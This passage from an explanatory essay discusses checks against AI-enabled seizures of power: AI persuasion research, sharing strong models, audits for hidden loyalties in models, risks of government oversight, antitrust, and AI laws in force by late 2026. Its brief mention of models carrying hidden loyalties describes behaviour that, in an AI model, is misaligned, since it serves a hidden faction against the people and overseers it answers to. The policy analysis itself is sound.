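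The model covers only how an elite would use persuasion, and assumes that persuasion works. "Polarisation" here means an even split of opinion, not hatred between the two sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which leading AI models wrote only slightly more persuasive text than people did, and in which persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. They also suggest that people might become more stubborn once they know that AI can argue for anything. That would protect voters from manipulation, but also make it harder to warn them about a real seizure of power.

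### Checks and the history behind them

Sharing access to strong models relies on the same mechanism as Acemoglu and Robinson's Red Queen effect, in which neither side gives up because each can keep pace. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best AI widely where that is safe, otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Sharing seems the most direct way to stop a lead from growing, but it would achieve little if the recipients lacked enough computing power to use the models. It could also help terrorists with biological weapons, so the case for sharing is weakest for the most dangerous abilities.

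Weber argued that officials gain an advantage when they know more than the people supervising them, and outside audits address this advantage. An auditor could look for hidden loyalties or for powerful models that a company was using in secret. But an auditor who relies on the company's staff and tools could become as dependent on them as Qing magistrates were on their clerks. Auditors also need someone with the power to act on what they find.

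Limits on officials' use of AI, like constitutional limits on a king, last only if someone else can enforce them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that democracies also build systems with features that support authoritarian rule. These features, which include merged databases, too much trust in automated decisions and gaps in oversight, do not require advanced AI. Some safeguards are only symbolic. An elected government could therefore unintentionally leave its successor most of the tools of a police state.

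Antitrust law breaks up economic power before its owner can turn it into other kinds of power. Frey credits American authorities with opening the computer industry to newcomers by making IBM sell its software separately from its machines and by breaking up the telephone monopoly AT&T. But Akimitsu points out that the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain are abroad or controlled by foreign states, so American antitrust law cannot reach them. Governments have to use export controls and subsidies instead, which give them more power over the industry.

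Any strict control of AI carries a similar risk. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. It imagines the American government putting all AI development under a secret council to stay ahead of China, and company executives gradually gaining control of the council. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise note that surveillance can catch people who merely disagree with the government as well as people plotting a coup. As with the canal coordinator, authority granted for a real need could become hard to take back. Splitting the job among a legislature, courts and independent inspectors would reduce the danger, though it would probably slow decisions.

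The measures that had become law by December 2026 dealt mostly with transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, it will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

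Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts military and national security uses. Since August 2025, it has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these rules requires developers to share their strongest models with anyone.

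The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's new law was the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.
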